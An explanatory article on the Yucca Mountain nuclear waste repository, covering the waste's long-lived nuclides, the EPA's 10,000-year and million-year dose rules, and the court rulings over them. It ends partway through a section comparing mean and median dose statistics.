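# Yucca Mountain: showing that a nuclear waste repository would meet its limits for up to a million years

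## The waste, the mountain and the agencies

Yucca Mountain is a desert ridge in southern Nevada, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, where the United States government planned to bury its most radioactive waste in a repository, a permanent underground disposal site. In 1987 Congress made it the only site the Department of Energy (DOE) could study for a repository, and in 2008 the department applied for permission to build there. The application is still undecided, and no waste has gone into the mountain. By law the ridge remains the country's only candidate site, though Congress has given the project no new money since fiscal year 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

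To win permission, DOE had to show that radiation doses to people living nearby would stay under fixed limits for 10,000 years after closure and, under a later version of the rules, for a million. By comparison, recorded human history covers about 5,000 years, as the judges noted in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, on the first version of the rules.

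### What would go into the mountain

Most of the waste is spent nuclear fuel from power stations. Fresh fuel consists of uranium pellets stacked inside metal rods 12 to 15 feet long, and it gives off little radiation. About 3 to 5% of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. In the reactor, most of the uranium-235 breaks into lighter atoms called fission products, many of which are highly radioactive. Some of the much more plentiful uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. After a few years the fuel can no longer sustain a chain reaction efficiently, and operators remove it. It is then far more dangerous than when it went in. They keep it in pools of water until it has cooled for some years, and often move it afterwards to dry casks elsewhere on the plant's grounds.

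The remainder is high-level waste, the residue of reprocessing, in which chemists dissolve spent fuel to recover plutonium and uranium. In the United States, nearly all of it comes from making nuclear weapons (Holt 2021, *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*). It begins as an acidic liquid. DOE still holds most of it in underground tanks and has turned some into glass.

The law caps the repository at 70,000 metric tons of waste, of which 63,000 would be commercial spent fuel, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Licensing Yucca Mountain*. American power plants held about 99,000 metric tons of spent fuel in May 2026, some 36,000 more than the repository would be allowed to take, and they add roughly 2,200 a year.

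The waste stays hazardous for so long because of a few nuclides (particular kinds of radioactive atom) with long half-lives. A half-life is the time in which half of any quantity of a nuclide decays, so if it is T years, the fraction left after t years is 2 to the power −t/T. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, the fission products that make fresh spent fuel so hot, have half-lives of about 30 years, and only about a thousandth of them remains after three centuries. If they were the only hazard, storing the waste in a well-guarded warehouse might be enough. The following table applies this formula to the nuclides that matter over the periods in the Yucca Mountain rules.

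| Nuclide | Half-life in years | Left after 10,000 years | Left after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technetium-99 | about 211,000 | 97% | 4% |
| Iodine-129 | about 17 million | over 99.9% | 96% |
| Neptunium-237 | over 2 million | 99.7% | about 72% |
| Plutonium-239 | over 24,000 | 75% | less than a trillionth |
| Plutonium-242 | about 375,000 | 98% | 16% |

(The neptunium row understates the amount, because other nuclides in the waste decay into neptunium during the first few thousand years.)

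The danger from a nuclide depends on how much of it the waste contains, how easily water carries it, and what it does inside a body. A long half-life doesn't by itself make a nuclide dangerous, because it means fewer decays each second from the same number of atoms. Technetium-99 and iodine-129 dissolve readily and travel at nearly the speed of the groundwater, so they would be among the first to reach a well if packages leaked. Neptunium tends to move more slowly and plutonium binds strongly to rock, so both matter more at late times. The original limits stopped at 10,000 years, when hardly any of the technetium, iodine or neptunium will have decayed. After a million years, almost all the plutonium-239 will be gone, but some plutonium-242 will remain.

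### The planned repository

Yucca Mountain consists of layers of ash from volcanic eruptions more than 10 million years ago. It stands in a desert, partly on the former nuclear bomb testing range, and two major aquifers lie beneath it. DOE planned to put the waste about 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. The design that the D.C. Circuit described in 2004 had more than fifty horizontal tunnels, each about 2,000 feet long and over 16 feet wide, with steel supports, rock bolts and wire mesh to hold back the rock. The waste would lie in the tunnels in sealed metal cylinders called waste packages. Metal covers called drip shields would stand over the packages to keep off water and falling rocks.

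Some of the water from rain and melted snow on the ridge doesn't evaporate and seeps down through the first 1,000 feet of rock. Some of that may drip into a tunnel and land on a drip shield. The water can reach the waste only if corrosion or a rockfall has breached both the shield and the package underneath. It can then dissolve some of the waste and carry it down through the second 1,000 feet of rock to the water table. The groundwater there generally flows south-southeast, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's final rule for the site, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008). That takes it towards the farming community of Amargosa Valley, where people could drink it or water crops with it.

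Each stage of this journey is a barrier. DOE called the metal parts engineered barriers and the rock natural barriers. It expected the metal to fail thousands of years from now, and the rock to then slow and dilute whatever escaped. The design relies heavily on dryness and distance, and also on metals whose behaviour over such periods nobody has observed.

DOE planned to leave the tunnels open for decades or even centuries before sealing every opening to the surface. Its 2008 cost estimate assumed closure in 2133 and put the whole programme at $96.2 billion in 2007 dollars. Much less was built than planned. *What America Owes The Nuclear Future* describes a 5-mile tunnel that Ialenti visited in 2023, while he worked for DOE. Its side chambers once housed experiments on the rock and its water, and it has rails for waste trains that never ran.

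### Who chose, who sets the limits, who decides

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for disposing of the waste and charged the companies that generated it a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. It required DOE to nominate at least five possible sites and recommend three to the President for detailed study. In 1986 the Energy Secretary picked Deaf Smith County in Texas, Hanford in Washington State, and Yucca Mountain.

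The three-way comparison never took place because Congress amended the Act in December 1987 and ended work at every site but Yucca Mountain. The D.C. Circuit attributed this to the cost and slowness of studying three sites at once, while the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal* emphasizes opposition from the states concerned. The amendment became known as the "Screw Nevada Bill". DOE now had to establish only whether Yucca Mountain was good enough, rather than find the best of three sites. If it wasn't, DOE had to go back to Congress for instructions. Nevada kept a right to object and used it in 2002, but Congress overrode the objection.

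Three agencies share the rest of the work.

- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limits on radiation. Under the Energy Policy Act of 1992 it had to write limits for Yucca Mountain alone.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent regulator, turns those limits into licensing rules and decides whether an application meets them. Its staff review the application, a board of administrative judges hears challenges from the state and others, and the commissioners make the final decision.
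- DOE investigates the site, designs the repository, applies for the licence and would run the place afterwards. It also carries the burden of proof: in the words of the EPA's rule, it "must demonstrate, using performance assessment" that the limits will hold.

DOE applied for the licence and also produced the main evidence for granting it, as is normal in nuclear licensing. The NRC had its own ways to check the work, such as using a federally funded research centre in San Antonio and asking DOE for more information, but its reviewers mostly examined DOE's analysis.

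DOE would have needed a construction authorisation first, then a separate licence to bring waste to the site and, much later, approval to close it. The 2008 application covers only the construction authorisation.

### What a millirem is

The limits are yearly radiation doses to a person, measured in millirem (mrem). A dose here is the energy that radiation deposits in the body, weighted by how harmful that type of radiation is and which organs it reaches. One hundred millirem equal one millisievert, the international unit.

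People constantly receive radiation from rock, soil, radon gas and cosmic rays. The EPA puts this natural background at about 300 mrem a year in the United States. A chest X-ray adds roughly 10 mrem. The EPA rule allows the repository to add at most 15 mrem a year, a twentieth of natural background, during the first 10,000 years, and at most 100 mrem a year, a third of natural background, from then until a million years.

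These doses are too small for anyone exposed to them to notice, but the concern is that they could cause cancer. Holt reports that when the EPA first proposed the 15 mrem limit, it calculated that a person receiving that dose would have about a 7 in a million risk of fatal cancer for each year of exposure. Regulators usually assume that risk is proportional to dose, which would make the risk from 100 mrem about 47 in a million.

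### Deciding before anyone can see

A performance assessment is a probabilistic computer analysis of what could happen to a repository, how likely each sequence of events is, and what radiation doses would result. DOE's total system performance assessment (TSPA) covered every step from rainfall on the ridge to the dose received by a hypothetical person living along the path of groundwater flowing from the repository.

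DOE had to rely on such an analysis because no direct test is possible. An aircraft maker can fly a prototype before regulators certify the type, and if testing misses a design flaw, accidents will reveal it within years. At Yucca Mountain, the NRC has to decide on a licence before any of the predicted outcomes occur. The 1982 Act gave it three years from the date of the application to decide on construction, with a possible fourth, but the doses in question might not occur for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Anyone who made or accepted a wrong projection would die long before the error could be discovered.

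Part of the analysis could still be checked. The NRC's rules require DOE to run a performance confirmation programme, which would monitor whether the rock and the metal were behaving as DOE had assumed. If water entered the tunnels faster than expected, or the packages corroded sooner, instruments could detect it while the tunnels were still open. But a century of monitoring would cover only 1% of the original compliance period (the time for which the applicant must show that the limits are met) and 0.01% of the later one. It could never measure the dose to somebody in the distant future, which is the quantity the law limits.

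### Dates

- 1982: Congress passes the Nuclear Waste Policy Act.
- 1986: The Energy Secretary recommends sites in Texas, Washington State and Nevada for study.
- 1987: Congress restricts the search to Yucca Mountain.
- 1992: Congress orders the EPA to write limits specific to the site, following advice from the National Academy of Sciences.
- 1998: DOE misses its 31 January deadline to start collecting spent fuel from the power companies. They sue, and by September 2025 the government has paid them and other reactor owners $12.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026).
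- 2001: The EPA issues limits that apply for 10,000 years.
- 2002: President George W. Bush approves the site, and Congress overrides Nevada's objection.
- 2004: The D.C. Circuit strikes down the 10,000-year period.
- 2008: DOE submits its application, 8,600 pages long, on 3 June. In the autumn the EPA issues limits that extend to a million years.
- 2010: The Obama administration tries to withdraw the application. The NRC's licensing board refuses.
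- 2011: With its funding running out, the NRC suspends the hearing.
- 2013: The D.C. Circuit orders the NRC to resume its review with the money it has left.
- 2015: The NRC's staff finish their safety report. They find that the application meets the requirements, except that DOE lacks the necessary land and water rights.
- 2016: The staff complete a supplement on groundwater to the environmental impact statement. The hearing stays suspended.
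- 2017 to 2019: The first Trump administration asks three times for money to restart licensing, and Congress declines each time.
- January 2026: DOE invites states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include disposal sites.
- July 2026: DOE names Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah as finalists. Northey and Camacho (2026), in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*, report that the administration wants to move past Yucca Mountain as the sole repository.
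- August 2026: Nevada's two senators prepare a bill to rule out the site permanently, according to Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*.
- October 2026: Nevada Democrats in Congress, Representative Dina Titus among them, have reintroduced repeal legislation, as Boger (2026), in *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain*, reports.
- November 2026: DOE has signed memoranda of understanding with all five finalist states. The 1987 amendment is still in force.

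## The ten-thousand-year rule and the court that struck it down

The EPA settled on 10,000 years long before it wrote a rule for Yucca Mountain. In October 1976 President Ford ordered a larger federal effort to find a permanent disposal method, and the EPA got the job of writing environmental standards for it. Congress later set a deadline of January 1984. The agency missed it, and the Natural Resources Defense Council and four other environmental groups sued. The EPA published the rule in September 1985 (Federal Register, 1985). Known as 40 CFR 191 from its place in the Code of Federal Regulations, it applied to any U.S. repository for spent fuel or high-level waste.

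### A limit worked out from deaths

The main part of the rule limited the total radioactivity that could escape from a repository over 10,000 years. The EPA wanted to limit cancers across the whole population, so its staff started from a number of deaths and worked backwards to the release limit.

They modelled several typical repositories, each holding the waste from 100,000 metric tons of reactor fuel, and estimated that the releases would cause between about ten and a little over a hundred premature cancer deaths in 10,000 years. They also estimated how many deaths the original uranium ore would have caused if nobody had mined it, and got anything from 10 to 100,000, depending on the assumptions. The EPA then chose a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, or one every ten years. Repositories seemed able to stay under it, and it was no higher than the midpoint of the range for unmined ore. (It is the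 midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of 10 and 100,000 is about 50,000.)

Finally, the staff calculated how many curies of each nuclide would cause 1,000 deaths if they escaped, and rounded the answers to the nearest power of ten. (One curie is 37 billion decays a second.) For uranium the limit came to 100 curies per 1,000 tons of fuel, or 10,000 curies for a repository holding 100,000 tons. In the Federal Register notice, the EPA called the death toll "a speculative calculation" and warned readers to use it only for comparing risks.

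Several nuclides may escape together, so the rule adds up their shares of the limits. If Q is the quantity of a nuclide released over 10,000 years and L is its limit, then

R = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + Q₃/L₃ + …

and the release is within the limit if R is no more than 1. A repository that released 50% of its uranium limit and 60% of its plutonium limit would have an R of 1.1, which is too much.

Nobody can know R in advance, because it depends on earthquakes, drilling and other chance events. The EPA therefore limited the probability of each size of release.

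| Size of release over 10,000 years | Chance must be below |
|---|---|
| More than the limit (R above 1) | 1 in 10 |
| More than ten times the limit (R above 10) | 1 in 1,000 |

If DOE simulated 10,000 possible futures for a site, the rule allowed fewer than 1,000 of them to exceed the limit and fewer than ten to exceed ten times the limit. It set no limit on releases less likely than 1 in 1,000, so a site with a 1-in-2,000 chance of an enormous release could pass. The EPA had in mind events such as a new volcano outside any known volcanic area, and saw no benefit to public health in regulating them. Its 1982 draft had been stricter, with allowed probabilities ten times smaller.

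The EPA chose 10,000 years because it wanted a period long enough to tell good sites from bad ones, but short enough that major geological change was unlikely and modellers could plausibly project what would happen. Over 1,000 years, all the sites it had modelled looked about equally good, because groundwater moves slowly and the waste packages would stay intact. The EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, agreed that modellers could extend their methods to 10,000 years "with reasonable confidence", though it wanted DOE to look somewhat further ahead when choosing among sites.

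The 10,000-year period was partly a tool for comparing sites, but it lost that purpose in December 1987, when Congress left DOE with only one site to study.

The 1985 rule also protected individuals, but for a much shorter time. The EPA's 1982 draft contained no limit on individual doses. Commenters pointed out that a repository could be safe for the population as a whole and still harm the few people who drank from a nearby well. The EPA agreed, and added a limit of 25 mrem a year to the whole body, for 1,000 years. It argued that a longer period would require predicting concentrations in every possible path of groundwater, which would be "quite difficult". It also argued that, at some sites, only very expensive waste packages could ensure compliance for 10,000 years, and that these would do little to protect the population at large.

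### The First Circuit upholds one period and returns the other

Environmental groups and four states (Maine, Vermont, Minnesota and Texas) challenged the rule. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit decided their suits in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) and reached opposite conclusions about the two periods.

Minnesota argued that the EPA had no scientific basis for choosing 10,000 years for the release limits. The judges thought the agency had explained its choice adequately and upheld it. They cited a Supreme Court instruction that courts should defer most when an agency makes scientific decisions "at the frontiers of science".

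The First Circuit was less satisfied with the 1,000-year period for individuals. The EPA had added this limit because protecting the population did not protect everyone in it. Yet it justified stopping at 1,000 years by saying that a longer limit would bring little benefit to populations. The court objected that this reason considered only the effect on the population, which the limit for individuals was never meant to change. The EPA's own documents showed that some salt sites might protect individuals for 10,000 years without any engineered barriers, and that copper canisters might do the same in basalt. The judges were also disturbed that the limit would apparently not affect where DOE put a repository or how well it built the packages. They told the EPA to reconsider the 1,000-year period or give better reasons for it, but did not rule that the period was wrong.

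The court also found that the EPA had failed to reconcile its individual limit with the Safe Drinking Water Act and had added a separate groundwater provision without giving the public a chance to comment. It threw out the whole disposal half of the rule, including the 10,000-year release limits it had just approved.

Congress restored the approved parts in 1992, in a law about the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), DOE's repository in New Mexico for plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work. The same law exempted Yucca Mountain from the general disposal standard. In December 1993 the EPA replaced the rest, setting a new individual limit of 15 mrem a year for 10,000 years, according to the preamble to its 2001 rule.

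The First Circuit had approved the ten-thousand-year period for limits on total releases, where it helped to separate good sites from bad. The EPA now also applied it to limits on individual doses, so the protection of individuals stopped after ten thousand years. The agency was asking applicants to project individual doses over a period ten times longer than the one it had thought manageable in 1985.

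### Congress brings in the Academy

Congress had exempted Yucca Mountain from the general standard, so the site needed its own. Section 801 of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the EPA to write one that set a maximum yearly radiation dose to individuals. Congress also brought in the National Academy of Sciences, a private body of scientists that it had chartered to advise the government. The standard had to be "based upon and consistent with" what the Academy found and recommended. The EPA had one year to issue the standard after receiving the Academy's advice.

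The Academy had to determine whether a limit on individual doses would protect the general public, whether future guards and caretakers could be relied on to keep people from breaching the repository, and whether scientists could predict the chance that people would breach it over 10,000 years.

Section 801 did not specify how closely the EPA had to follow the Academy's answers. The conference report, in which members of both chambers explained what they meant by the final text, suggested that the EPA did not have to follow them closely. According to the D.C. Circuit, the members wanted "expert scientific guidance" from the Academy, did not want it to set the standard, and did not intend to limit the EPA's discretion over public health. But the words they enacted were "based upon and consistent with", and the outcome of the case twelve years later depended on what that phrase required.

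### What the Academy's committee found

The National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, convened a committee that held five open meetings with more than fifty invited scientists and engineers. The committee published its conclusions in August 1995 as *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*. It found "no scientific basis" for ending the compliance period at 10,000 years. It recommended that DOE show compliance at the time of greatest risk, whenever that came, as long as the geology remained stable, which it expected to be about a million years.

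One objection to the 10,000-year limit was that it could expire before the risk peaked. Calculations supplied to the committee suggested that the peak might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after closure, or even later. The committee warned that such a cut-off might be inconsistent with protecting public health, and repeated an earlier Research Council complaint that it "makes compliance rather easy".

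The other part was whether anyone could calculate so far ahead. In a chapter that the National Academies Press has put online, the committee split this into several questions, including whether scientists understand the relevant processes well enough to make quantitative estimates, whether adequate mathematical methods exist, and whether the results can be combined into one figure to compare with a limit. It answered yes to each for most physical and geologic aspects of the repository.

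Over a million years, Yucca Mountain will have earthquakes, changes of climate and perhaps volcanic eruptions. It is "stable" in the sense that the committee thought scientists could put bounds on how often these happen and how severe they are, and so include them in a calculation.

The committee also disputed the assumption that a projection gets steadily worse the further it goes. It accepted that overall uncertainty grows with time, but much of the uncertainty about the rock comes from how it varies from place to place, which is as much of a problem for year 100 as for year 500,000. Some things may even become more certain. For example, exactly when the packages fail could make a great difference to the dose in year 12,000, but much less to the dose in year 500,000 if most of them have failed by then.

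The committee saw no scientific way to predict how people will live near the mountain in the far future. It thought reasonable extrapolation could reach only decades or, at most, a few hundred years ahead. It therefore recommended that the rule prescribe cautious but reasonable assumptions about future people, based on present knowledge. It also accepted that experiments could not directly confirm the projections for the whole repository or even for its components.

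The committee judged the analysis "feasible" but had not done it. The introduction to its report, also online at the National Academies Press, lists eight matters the committee did not address. It did not decide what level of risk was acceptable, whether the country needed a repository soon, or whether Yucca Mountain was suitable. It also made no new calculations and did not evaluate DOE's assessments "in a detailed, rigorous way".

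It added that the choice of period "also has policy aspects that we have not addressed". For instance, the EPA might want to treat radioactive waste the same way as other long-lived hazardous waste. The EPA would try to use this allowance for policy.

### The EPA keeps its number

The EPA proposed its rule for Yucca Mountain in August 1999. It favoured 10,000 years but asked for comments on the Academy's alternative.

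DOE, which would have to show that the repository met the limit, supported the shorter period. Lake Barrett, the acting head of its waste office, wrote that a significantly longer one would be "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". Robert Loux, who ran Nevada's nuclear projects agency, wanted the limit to cover the time of the highest projected doses, as the Academy had recommended. Each side's position served its own interests. DOE expected its metal packages to keep most of the waste from reaching anyone for 10,000 years, so a longer period would make its task much harder and give Nevada more to challenge. Those interests don't make either side wrong, and the EPA shared DOE's doubts about very long projections.

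The final rule came out in June 2001, almost five years after the deadline in section 801. It capped the dose to a hypothetical person living near the site at 15 mrem a year for 10,000 years. A separate standard held groundwater to the limits for public drinking water over the same period, including 4 mrem a year from nuclides that emit beta particles or photons.

DOE had to calculate the peak dose after 10,000 years, within the period of geologic stability, and publish it in the project's environmental impact statement. No limit applied to that dose, so DOE could have published a peak of 500 mrem a year and still complied.

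In the preamble, the EPA conceded a good deal to the Academy. DOE estimated that most nuclides would not reach places where people now live within 10,000 years, and the EPA wrote that this finding "alone seems to indicate" that a protective period should be longer. It still chose 10,000 years because it doubted that later dose figures would be meaningful enough to support a licence. A computer model can calculate a dose for year 700,000 as easily as for year 700, but the EPA did not know how much confidence a regulator should require in the later figure. It gave five reasons for its choice.

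1. **Other hazardous waste.** The EPA already required companies that inject hazardous waste into deep wells to show that it would stay put for 10,000 years. This was the kind of consistency the Academy had mentioned. However, the agency also disclosed that it had picked the figure for wells partly to match draft and final rules on nuclear waste, so the precedent was partly a copy of its own earlier choice.
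2. **The general standard.** Since 1993, 40 CFR 191 had used 10,000 years for individuals. It covered the same kinds of waste, although Congress had exempted Yucca Mountain from it.
3. **Uncertainty about people and climate.** The EPA thought the Academy had not fully dealt with this. It expected the area to stay broadly as it is for 10,000 years, because the Sierra Nevada keeps rain away. Over longer periods the climate would pass through several ice ages, and rule-makers would have to invent the people who lived through them. Over a million years, humans themselves might evolve.
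4. **Other countries.** Many foreign repository programmes also assessed performance over 10,000 years.
5. **Precedent and design.** No national or international radiation programme had ever regulated to the time of peak dose. The EPA also thought that a 10,000-year period would focus attention on the parts of a repository that people can control, such as its packages and layout, and that good design might lower or delay the peak even after the limit expired.

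The first, second and fourth reasons, and half of the fifth, amount to the claim that other rules used 10,000 years or that none had used a longer period. Such precedent is of some use to a regulator who wants to treat similar wastes alike, but it isn't evidence of when the danger from this repository would end.

The third reason is stronger, though it doesn't support 10,000 years in particular. If scientists can foresee human society for only a few centuries, a dose estimate for year 8,000 depends on hypothetical people just as one for year 800,000 does. The EPA had already addressed this by telling DOE to assume that people would go on living as they do now. The remaining worry was that this assumption becomes more artificial over time, and that arguments about which version of it to use would overwhelm the licensing hearing. This seems a fair concern, but it supports fixing the assumptions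 by rule, as the Academy recommended, at least as well as it supports a cut-off.

If the limit applies for only 10,000 years, a waste package that lasts 12,000 years passes whatever happens afterwards. Compliance then depends much more on the metal package than on the rock, although waste is buried deep underground because the rock will still be there after the metal has gone.

### Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA

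Nevada, environmental groups, local governments and the nuclear industry sued over decisions by the EPA, the NRC, DOE, the President and Congress. The D.C. Circuit heard thirteen petitions together in January 2004 and ruled on 9 July.

The court first had to decide whether anyone could sue. Federal courts hear a case only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a ruling could put right. The EPA said it wasn't self-evident that Nevada or the environmental groups had standing, because the doses might be thousands of years away and no one now living would receive them.

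To establish standing, the groups relied on Ed Goedhart, a member of two of them who lived and worked in Amargosa Valley, eighteen miles from the mountain. He argued that a lax standard would let waste contaminate his community's water. The D.C. Circuit accepted that radioactive material might take thousands of years to get there, but it found his injury "actual or imminent" because he lived beside land where the government planned to bury 70,000 metric tons of nuclear waste. In an earlier case, a court had given standing to the neighbours of a landfill on similar grounds. Because the judges treated living next to the repository as the harm, they did not have to decide whether anyone alive can sue on behalf of people in the distant future.

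The judges then turned to the 10,000-year rule, in a part of the opinion that Judge Tatel wrote. At that time, courts judged an agency's reading of a law by a two-step test from the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question and, if it had, followed what Congress said. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the law differently.

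Neither side won at the first step. Earlier cases had treated "based on" and "consistent with" as flexible phrases, and the conference report did not specify how the EPA must use the Academy's work. The EPA claimed that Congress had meant 10,000 years. It noted that section 801 mentioned that period in its question about people breaking into the repository, and that the First Circuit had already upheld it in the general standard. The judges replied that Congress had told the agency to choose a period by following the Academy.

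So the EPA needed only a permissible reading of the statute at the second step, where agencies usually win, but it lost. The Academy had recommended applying the limit at the time of peak risk, and had considered and rejected a 10,000-year period. The EPA acknowledged both facts but adopted 10,000 years anyway, "[d]espite NAS's recommendation", as its preamble put it. The judges concluded that this could not reasonably be called "consistent with" the Academy's recommendation.

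The EPA had three further defences.

- The Academy had said that the choice of period had policy aspects. The judges called this "far too thin a reed". A remark that policy matters does not turn a recommendation of peak risk into a recommendation of whatever period best suits the agency's policy.
- The Academy had found human behaviour unpredictable beyond a few centuries. That was true, but it had reached its conclusion about the 10,000-year limit with this in mind.
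- DOE had to calculate and publish the later peak dose. The judges described this as a "nod" to the Academy. It had recommended a limit at the peak, and the rule imposed none.

The court struck the 10,000-year period from the EPA's rule and from the NRC's licensing rule, which had copied it. It said the EPA could either write a new standard based on and consistent with the Academy's findings or ask Congress for permission to depart from them. The EPA wrote a new standard, which became its 2008 rule.

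Nevada won only its challenge to the 10,000-year period, which determined how far into the future DOE had to look. Almost all the other claims in the litigation failed. Nevada lost its objections to how the EPA had defined "disposal" and to the size of the area around the repository where the dose limit did not apply. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, failed to overturn the groundwater limit. The court upheld the NRC's licensing rule except for its 10,000-year period. Nevada and its local governments also argued that Congress had acted unconstitutionally by making one state bear the burden of the whole country's waste, but the judges found that Congress has authority over federal property. They declined to review how DOE and the President had come to recommend the site.

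### What the judges did not decide

The D.C. Circuit found that the EPA's rule conflicted with the Academy's report. It did not find that anyone can reliably project a dose a million years ahead. Nevada had also argued that the ten-thousand-year cut-off was arbitrary and capricious. Ruling on that claim might have required the judges to assess the EPA's scientific reasoning, but they did not need to decide it.

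In 1987 the First Circuit accepted the EPA's view that scientifically reliable assessments were unattainable beyond 10,000 years. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit in effect held the agency to the opposite view. Neither court had tested the models. The rulings differed because the law in 1987 left the scientific judgement to the EPA, while section 801 later tied the agency to the judgement of the National Academy of Sciences. Without that section, the 10,000-year limit might well have survived.

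The judges arguably read section 801 too strictly. The conference report disclaimed any intent to limit the EPA's discretion. The National Research Council summary shows that the committee offered its suggestions on policy questions only as starting points and expected that the final rule "could differ markedly" from them. If the length of the period was mainly a policy question, the EPA was entitled to decide it independently.

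I think the court nevertheless had the better of the argument, because the committee did not put the compliance period among its policy suggestions.

The Academy gave technical grounds for assessing compliance at the peak dose, as the EPA acknowledged in its preamble. The court also left the agency considerable discretion. The judges wrote that "this might be a very different case" if the EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted the standard for policy reasons that the Academy had not considered.

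The EPA could not discard the committee's finding as its starting point, but that finding was modest. The committee had not examined DOE's assessments in detail, and it had judged only that such assessments were feasible for most of the physical system. After the ruling, DOE had to produce an assessment that would stand up in a licensing hearing.

### If the case came up today

In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They may give weight to an agency's view, but they no longer have to accept a permissible reading just because the law is ambiguous.

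The end of *Chevron* deference would probably not have rescued the 10,000-year rule. The EPA lost even when courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, and it would now have to persuade judges that its reading was the best one. Its most promising argument would be that Congress deliberately gave it discretion in section 801. Courts must still respect such grants of discretion, but they also decide the limits. The EPA would still struggle to show that a 10,000-year period was "consistent with" the Academy's findings when the Academy had expressly rejected that period.

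The change matters more for a rule that only partly follows the Academy's recommendations, for instance by extending the limit to the time of peak dose but making it less strict for later years. Under *Chevron*, the EPA could have defended such a compromise as one of several permissible readings of the law. Now a court would have to decide how far a rule can depart from the recommendations and still be "consistent with" them, and its answer might favor either Nevada or the industry. The Supreme Court also said that its decision did not by itself reopen earlier cases that relied on *Chevron*, so the 2004 ruling still stands.

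*Loper Bright* did not end the kind of deference that the First Circuit showed in 1987. Judges still give agencies considerable latitude on questions of fact and scientific judgement, provided the agencies explain their reasoning. If Congress repealed the requirement that the EPA's standard be consistent with the Academy's findings, a court could uphold a well-explained conclusion by the EPA that projections beyond 10,000 years are too uncertain to use.

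## The million-year rule of 2008

After the 2004 ruling, some commenters urged the EPA to keep its 10,000-year limit and justify it better, arguing that the D.C. Circuit had objected mainly to how the agency presented its case. The EPA disagreed. It could not see how to reconcile its policy concerns with the Academy's advice to assess compliance at the time of greatest risk, so it extended the limit to a million years. Because it had doubts about such distant projections, it made the limit less strict after year 10,000.

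The agency published a proposal in August 2005 and the final rule three years later.

| Time after closure | 2005 proposal | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 years | 15 mrem a year, judged by the mean | 15 mrem a year, judged by the mean |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | 350 mrem a year, judged by the median | 100 mrem a year, judged by the mean |

The separate groundwater standard did not change and still ends after 10,000 years. The D.C. Circuit had found that the Academy made no recommendation about it, and the EPA refused to consider comments asking for an extension. Well water could therefore exceed today's drinking-water limits after year 10,000 without breaking the rule, as long as the person's total dose stayed within 100 mrem a year.

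### Why the rule stops at a million years

The Academy's committee had expected the geology to stay stable for a period "on the order of one million years", and some commenters thought this could mean as many as ten million. The EPA set the period at exactly one million years. It accepted that nobody can know the true figure, but it feared that without a fixed end, DOE and its opponents would keep arguing over whether the projected peak dose fell inside the period.

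The site's geology gave some support to the choice of a million years. The nearest potentially significant fault moves about 0.02 millimetres a year on average. Over 10,000 years that adds up to 20 centimetres, which is unlikely to matter, but over a million years it adds up to 20 metres, which might alter the site enough to undermine the models. A million years is also long enough to include strong earthquakes. Groundwater would take only thousands of years to travel from the repository to the people it might harm, so the calculation would still capture the effects of an earthquake in year 800,000.

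No other American regulation had a compliance period longer than 10,000 years, according to *The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Public Health and Safety Standards* (Clark, 2009), written by a member of the EPA's radiation office.

### Where 350 came from

The EPA based its proposal on natural radiation because it wanted a benchmark that would still make sense hundreds of thousands of years from now. Natural doses in the United States range from roughly 100 to 1,000 mrem a year, mainly because some places have much more radon, a radioactive gas that collects inside buildings. The agency took its estimate of the natural dose in Colorado, which was about 700 mrem a year according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* (2008), and subtracted its estimate for Amargosa Valley. The difference was 350 mrem a year. A person in Amargosa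 Valley could receive that much from the repository and still have a total dose no higher than the natural dose in Colorado today.

Nevada officials called the proposal "unlawful and arbitrary". Clark reports that the EPA received about 2,550 sets of comments, about 2,350 of them from mass mailings. Many commenters disagreed that natural radiation levels are a guide to how much more is safe. People in Colorado live with their natural dose because nobody can remove it, which is a poor reason to let a government facility impose a similar dose on someone else. The choice of Colorado also determined the limit, since a comparison with another state would have produced a different one.

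Commenters also questioned the estimates for Amargosa Valley. Some told the EPA that about 90% of the valley's residents lived in mobile homes, which affects how much radon they breathe indoors. Others wanted a different factor for converting radon levels into doses. The radon data were also sparse and mostly from the early 1990s. The agency concluded that there was no generally accepted way to do the calculation and dropped the method.

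### Mean and median

DOE's model produces many projections of the dose, each from a different combination of plausible values for inputs such as corrosion rates and water flow. Comparing these projections with a limit requires reducing them to a single statistic, and the choice of statistic can decide whether the repository passes.

Suppose that a model runs ten times, giving 10 mrem in nine runs and 2,000 mrem in the other. The median, the middle of the results when ranked by size, is 10 mrem. The arithmetic mean is

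(9 × 10 + 2,000) / 10 = 209 mrem.

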